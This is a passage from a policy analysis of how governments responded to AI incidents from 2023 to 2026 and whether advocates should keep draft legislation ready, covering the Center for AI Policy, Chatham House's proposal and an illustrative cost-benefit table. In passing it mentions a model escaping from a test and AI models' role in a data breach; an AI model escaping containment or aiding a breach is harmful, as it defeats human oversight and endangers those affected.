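The method has known weaknesses. In a test against matches judged by hand, the program found 97% of the real shared ideas, but about a third of the matches it flagged were false. The researchers then improved the filter for boilerplate but still warned of errors. They also state that shared text can't establish causation. The health-care law was an easy case because its bill number had no history. With most laws, it is hard to know whether an earlier bill influenced the later one or the reverse.

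The same approach could settle some open questions about AI laws. *Text as Policy*, a study of bills in US state legislatures, scored how similar pairs of bills were by the passages they shared, and checked the scores in three separate tests. Scoring the nearly 100 state chatbot bills the same way, along with SB 243, New York's law and the drafts that companies and campaigners circulate, would show which text spread. Interviews would still be needed to learn who sent it to whom.

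### Fit: whether the measure addressed the cause

Premise 3 was that measures prepared in advance are better than hasty ones. One test is whether a measure addressed the problem that prompted it.

Texts written before an incident fitted it well only when it resembled the one their drafters had in mind. DEFIANCE, written after the Swift images, would have let the women in the Grok images sue. Britain's offence covered people who ask a chatbot for such pictures, although it took effect too late to apply during the worst weeks. By contrast, AB 2655, which Berman introduced after the New Hampshire robocall, was used to respond to a parody, and the Kill Switch Act might not have covered the July breach.

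The FCC ruling is an odder case, since it was quick but made little difference to the robocall that prompted it.

Some improvised provisions fitted the problem better than the prepared ones beside them. In the Take It Down Act, the new removal rule dealt with the families' complaint that platforms did not respond, while the oldest wording covered only people who post real images. SB 243 deals directly with chatbots that discuss suicide, although legislators weakened it.

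Other improvised measures fit poorly with the problems that prompted them. The July 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful than those that had caused the alarm. The Commerce directive fit worst, because it restricted foreign nationals in response to a technique that anyone could use.

The directive took three days, while SB 243 took a year and went through committee analyses and hearings. Both were improvised, but only the directive was hasty. Premise 3 treats improvisation and haste as the same thing, and it seems plausible mostly because of cases like the directive, which was both.

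### Durability: what ended and why

Four of the eleven adopted measures are no longer in effect. A judge ruled against AB 2655 and AB 2839, Trump revoked Biden's order, and Commerce withdrew its own directive. Prepared measures were, if anything, the least durable, with two of the four no longer in effect, compared with one of the four mixed measures and one of the three improvised ones.

The type of instrument is a better guide to durability than whether the response was prepared or improvised. Two of the three purely executive acts have ended, and the third, Executive Order 14409, is six months old. Five of the seven measures that came from a legislature or an independent regulator are still in force. The other two, California's election laws, did not last even though drafting began months before the Harris video.

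Any ranking by durability is unreliable because most of the surviving measures are still new. Biden's order lasted 448 days. Of the seven surviving measures, only the FCC ruling, the Take It Down Act and the 2023 commitments have lasted longer. As of December 5, the EU's ban had applied for three days.

The directive was legally fragile. Mayer Brown noted that Commerce appeared to be treating an AI model itself as controlled technology for the first time. A January 2025 rule had covered only model weights, and the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce it. The firm said a more durable option was for officials to identify the technical features that worried them, then publish a control in a temporary category of the export list, so that every developer would know what was restricted. No court ordered the controls lifted. Lutnick withdrew them after his department reassessed the risk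 that the models would end up in the wrong hands, according to his statement in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

The directive's influence may last much longer than its 18 days. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the directive implicitly threatened every other developer and turned a voluntary review into licensing. The think tank consistently criticizes Trump, but its argument has some support, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely only after officials agreed. A legal commentary on Mondaq also expected participation to be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refused might attract scrutiny. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still asked which models the unpublished framework covers.

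Like the directive, Biden's order was easy to cancel, but part of its content survived. California and New York put its threshold of 10^26 operations into statutes. The threshold was a published number that legislators could debate and companies could check. The directive left behind mostly the companies' knowledge that Commerce could send another one.

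## Whether advocates should keep proposals ready

Outside advocates wrote some of the text that governments used after AI incidents. The clearest case is a law professor's 2013 model statute on intimate images. There is much less evidence that governments used text from organisations that work on the dangers of advanced AI. Their record bears on premise 4, that advocates' drafting makes the difference and is worth its cost. The Center for AI Policy, which followed the advice to keep proposals ready most faithfully, ran out of money about a year before Congress turned to the subject it had prepared for.

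### The case for ready texts

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, apply the advice to international agreements. They think that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding global rules on AI nearly impossible for now, and that a crisis could change this by making the consequences of inaction too serious to accept. They concede that past crises have not reliably led to good governance, but write that crises "do frequently produce governance of some kind" and that its quality depends heavily on what institutions and experts prepared beforehand.

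Chatham House sets three conditions for an "off-the-shelf" agreement. Governments must settle its core in advance, including the main obligations and the wording. They must be able to choose among its other parts to suit the crisis, and they must be ready to enforce it through existing bodies. They can postpone the most contentious questions, such as who bears the costs and how much sovereignty each country gives up.

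This plan seems unlikely to avoid the deadlock. If the United States and China can't coordinate now, they probably won't agree on a draft's main obligations either. If they postpone the contentious questions, they may have to negotiate them during a crisis. A smaller group of allies might make more progress.

The Kigali Amendment on refrigerants, Chatham House's main example, is also less helpful than it seems, because the US-led draft was one of several. According to IGSD (2016), an environmental policy institute, Micronesia and Mauritius were the first to propose an amendment, in 2009. The United States, Canada and Mexico followed in 2010 and resubmitted their text every year. By 2016 there were four rival proposals from 41 parties, and UNEP, the UN's environment programme, combined them in one document for the negotiators. In UNEP's report of the Kigali meeting, a speaker credited the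 deal to years of work by the parties and the political will behind the Paris climate agreement. No disaster seems to have prompted it. Kigali therefore supports proposing a text early and arguing over it in public for years, which Kingdon calls softening up, but it is poor evidence for holding a text back until a crisis.

gabsherm has American examples that did involve crises. The 2008 bank rescue passed within days and grew largely out of a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months earlier. After the SolarWinds hack became public in 2020, Congress drew heavily on recommendations that a federal commission had published nine months before, although the resulting law on reporting cyber incidents took until 2022. Surveillance proposals that already existed became the backbone of the PATRIOT Act within weeks of September 11. But gabsherm concedes that all three laws came out of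 relationships inside government. An outside group can't infer from them that officials would use its draft.

### The Center for AI Policy

Four volunteers with no political experience launched the Center for AI Policy in June 2023. In a May 2025 appeal for donations, its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that a policy window had arguably opened in spring 2023, when warnings from Sam Altman and others alarmed Congress, and that the AI safety movement had wasted it because it lacked a concrete policy and a network of advocates. The Center's strategy was to have both ready for the next window.

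The Center for AI Policy published a complete bill, *Model Legislation* (2024), in April 2024 and invited congressional offices to use "part or all" of it. The bill combined permits for advanced AI with hardware monitoring, liability reform, a new federal office and emergency powers. Four senators released a two-page framework the same month but, Green-Lowe noted, took until December to turn it into a bill. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) dates that bill to December 19, about two weeks before the Congress ended and the bill expired.

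Events have since supported Green-Lowe's argument for the emergency powers. He warned that a government with no legal authority over an AI emergency might do too little, because officials would hesitate over what the law allowed, or might overreact. Thirteen months later, the Commerce Department stretched an export rule to restrict Anthropic's models. The Center had foreseen the problem but had not persuaded anyone to enact its solution.

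By May 2025 the Center had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Its most concrete result was that three offices accepted its edits to their own bills, such as giving a safety office more power. Outsiders can't check this because Green-Lowe would not name the offices. None of the bills passed, which he blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress. He did not report that any member had introduced the Center's own bill.

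The Center's ten staff cost about $1.6 million a year. Its funding fell by more than half in 2025, and it closed soon after the appeal. In the Center's farewell newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, Kraus listed eight bills that the Center had endorsed but that had not passed.

This doesn't refute the strategy, because the crisis the Center was preparing for did not come while it existed. But the advice to keep proposals ready usually leaves out the cost of waiting. Storing a proposal is free, but keeping people who understand it and whom congressional staff trust means paying salaries every year. Donors may not want to fund those salaries for long if no law results.

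The 2026 memo that urges AI organisations to keep a crisis checklist is cheaper to follow, since existing staff can do the work. Its author says some people found planning based on the memo very helpful for the response to the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach, but doesn't name them. Congress passed nothing, so the planning presumably helped them organise their own work. The author also warns that a group will probably guess the wrong crisis, and that a group that declares an emergency too early can damage everyone else's credibility.

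### Objections, and what advocates can reply

Anton Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, compares the hope that a shock will spur action to the Maginot Line. Alarmed by Germany's behaviour in the 1930s, France hurried to complete fortifications against an assault like those of the First World War, but in 1940 German forces went around them. Leicht argues that a shock can speed up the wrong remedy. The Kill Switch Act may be an example, since its exception for structured testing might have excluded the breach that drew attention to it.

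Advocates can reduce this risk by writing clauses that can be adopted separately. A duty to report incidents is useful whether a model escapes from a test or helps a criminal break into a bank, whereas a complete licensing scheme depends on one account of the danger. Chatham House's modular agreements are based on the same reasoning.

Leicht also doubts that useful shocks will come, or that people will recognise them. Near misses rarely make national news, and job losses may spread too gradually to cause alarm. Investigators may discover that AI helped with a cyberattack or an engineered disease only after the public has moved on. The events of 2026 partly contradicted him. The Mythos announcement led to an executive order even though nobody had been hurt, and OpenAI admitted its models' role in the breach five days after Hugging Face disclosed it. A criminal group would not have admitted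 its role, though, so Leicht is right that policy organisations should get better at tracing harms to AI.

Leicht also worries that the first big shock will concern a side issue, such as deepfakes, and that politicians will have taken their positions by the time a more important shock arrives. Deepfakes did produce the one bill in this record that Congress passed. But members returned to AI safety in 2026, so Congress evidently had more than one chance. Leicht recommends forming alliances beforehand with unions, AI ethicists and others whom a shock might suddenly make influential. That seems sensible whichever shock comes first, because divisions among advocates have often weakened their cause.

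Another objection is that preparing for a crisis takes time from work that could succeed now. Whittlestone supports having blueprints ready, but also wants advocates to build political interest and look for measures that serve governments' existing goals. One example is better government monitoring of AI, which also appeals to officials concerned with growth or national security. NIST's 2024 testing agreements illustrate this well, because Trump's order built on them. Whittlestone wants organisations to coordinate, since doing everything would be "a long shot for any one individual or organisation".

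Some of the neglected work is small, such as endorsing an existing bill, which takes far less work than drafting a new one. Green-Lowe wrote that the Center was the only organisation listed as endorsing a 2024 bill to spend $5 million on screening orders for synthetic DNA, a bill he considered relatively uncontroversial.

Drafts also become outdated, some much faster than others. The Center's bill relied partly on computing thresholds that technical progress could make meaningless, so it required a new office to update them. The politics also changed, and in April 2025 the Center issued a version for Republicans that relied more on private auditors and less on officials. The model law on intimate images has lasted longer. Eight years after her first draft, Franks was still offering legislators an updated guide with a model state law in *Drafting an Effective “Revenge Porn” Law* (2021). Abandoned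 designs can also return. Fortune's *Trump’s AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era* (2026) reported in May that the Trump administration was close to adopting many of the Biden AI policies it had criticised.

Companies also prepare proposals. In the week of Trump's June order, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI proposed writing state laws such as California's SB 53 into federal law and then overriding the states. Altman met congressional leaders that same week. Few advocacy groups can match that access. There are more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists, by gabsherm's count. People who want to stop a measure may not need a proposal. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, attributed the cancelled May signing to industry figures,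 who only had to persuade Trump to wait.

Advocates can answer that this is a reason to have a draft ready, because officials in a hurry might otherwise see only the industry's. This is a good argument, but it supports a more modest goal than getting the draft passed. Even a draft with almost no chance of passing may be worth having, because officials could compare the industry's draft with it.

### Who wrote the texts that governments used

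The table covers the eleven measures that governments adopted.

| Measure | Known sources of its text or detailed content |
|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Cruz's staff; for real images, earlier bills based on Franks's model statute |
| Executive Order 14110 | White House staff; RAND, which Politico reported had supplied written drafts |
| California AB 2655 | Berman, with an advocacy group as sponsor |
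| July 2023 commitments | White House staff and the companies |
| Executive Order 14409 | The administration, extending earlier testing agreements with companies |
| FCC ruling on cloned voices | The agency, applying a 1991 statute |
| Commerce directive to Anthropic | The department |
| EU nudification ban | Members of the European Parliament |
| California SB 243 | Padilla; no outside sponsor |
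| California AB 2839 | Pellerin; outside help not established |
| UK creation offence | Owen's bill; outside help not established |

Legislators' offices and government staff make up most of the list, partly because outside help often leaves no public record. The share of outside drafting is probably higher than the list shows.

Franks's model statute is the best-documented case of an advocate's draft entering a bill. She wrote in *'Revenge Porn' Reform* that the statute, from 2013, was the template for the federal bill of 2016 and for numerous state laws. A biography on the website of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces makes a similar claim, though the subjects of such biographies often supply the text. A reporter for the Daily Dot, a more independent source, found that nobody had been more influential than Franks in creating the state laws. The Take It Down Act uses wording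 from the 2016 bill, so Franks's work entered federal law twelve years after her model statute.

Franks's draft was the basis for state laws throughout those years, and she had not kept it for a crisis, so the work was worthwhile long before Congress acted. She also couldn't control what Congress added, and her own group opposed the Act's removal rule.

Among groups worried about advanced AI, RAND came closest to a similar success, but its known proposals came only after ChatGPT's release. In a hostile letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Ted Cruz pointed out that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risks, had given RAND $16 million for that work in 2023.

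Open Philanthropy also funded more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, according to a Politico investigation relayed by Fortune (2023). A fellow in a senator's office can advise on a bill while colleagues are writing it, which is often more useful than sending them a finished one. But critics accused the funder of covert influence, and Cruz later used its grants to attack RAND.

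Outsiders can also influence a bill by criticising it. Obernolte and Trahan released their June 2026 draft to collect comments, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. The FRONTIER Act later addressed much of the objection to preemption that Bullock had published with LawAI, a legal research group. Other groups had complained about the same clause, so nobody can say whose criticism mattered, but a few pages of comments take much less work to write than a full bill.

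Advocates' drafting can therefore affect policy, although none of these adopted measures began as a complete bill from an AI safety organisation. There is better evidence that legislators are influenced by clauses they can copy and by people they already know.

### A worked choice

Suppose a three-person group worried about frontier models has two years to prepare for an incident. At the Center's average cost per employee, this would cost $960,000. The group could spend that time writing a full licensing bill, writing separable clauses on incident reports, preserving evidence, audits and time limits for emergency orders, or getting to know legislators who might sponsor legislation.

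The numbers below are assumptions, chosen to illustrate the choice. One of them, the 20% chance that the full bill suits the incident, has some basis in the record. Only four of the eleven incidents that triggered the measures compared earlier concerned frontier models, and a bill on the right subject can still fail to fit the details of the incident.

| | Full bill | Separable clauses | Time with sponsors |
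|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it suits the incident | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance that a legislator then uses it | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| Value if enacted, in points | 100 | 25 | 10 |
| Expected points if an incident occurs | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Expected points if none occurs | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Average if an incident is 50% likely | 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.85 |

The fourth row is the product of the three above it. The fifth is a separate assumption that clauses and contacts have some use in ordinary legislation, such as the annual defence bill. The scores leave out the chance that the measure passes, which the example treats as equal for every option. This favours the full bill, because a licensing scheme would meet more opposition than a reporting duty.

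Time with sponsors scores slightly higher than the clauses, but only if the chance of an incident is below 62.5%. The lead is also too small to mean much. If a few months of meeting legislators raised the chance that someone would use the group's clauses from 20% to 25%, the clauses would score about 2.1.

Changing the chance of an incident alone would not make the full bill the best choice. That would take a large change in one of the first two rows. With an incident still 50% likely, the group would need either about a one-in-five chance that a legislator would use the bill, which probably means already having a committed sponsor, or about a 75% chance that the bill would suit the incident. Few people in 2023 could have predicted the incidents of the next three years with that much confidence.

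Writing a full bill has a benefit that the scores don't measure. Congressional staff often asked the Center which department should house its proposed office, and while working out an answer, the Center learned that NIST did not want to enforce anything. A group that writes only clauses may never have to answer such questions.

The larger decision is whether to prepare at all. If one in ten such measures passes, roughly the rate for the congressional bills compared earlier, the best option is worth 0.185 points. Suppose the same three people could instead work on a state bill that is already moving and is worth 10 points. Raising its chance of passing by two percentage points would be worth 0.2 points, which is slightly more. On these assumptions, a group should take a real opportunity if it has one today, and it gives up much less by preparing if it doesn't.
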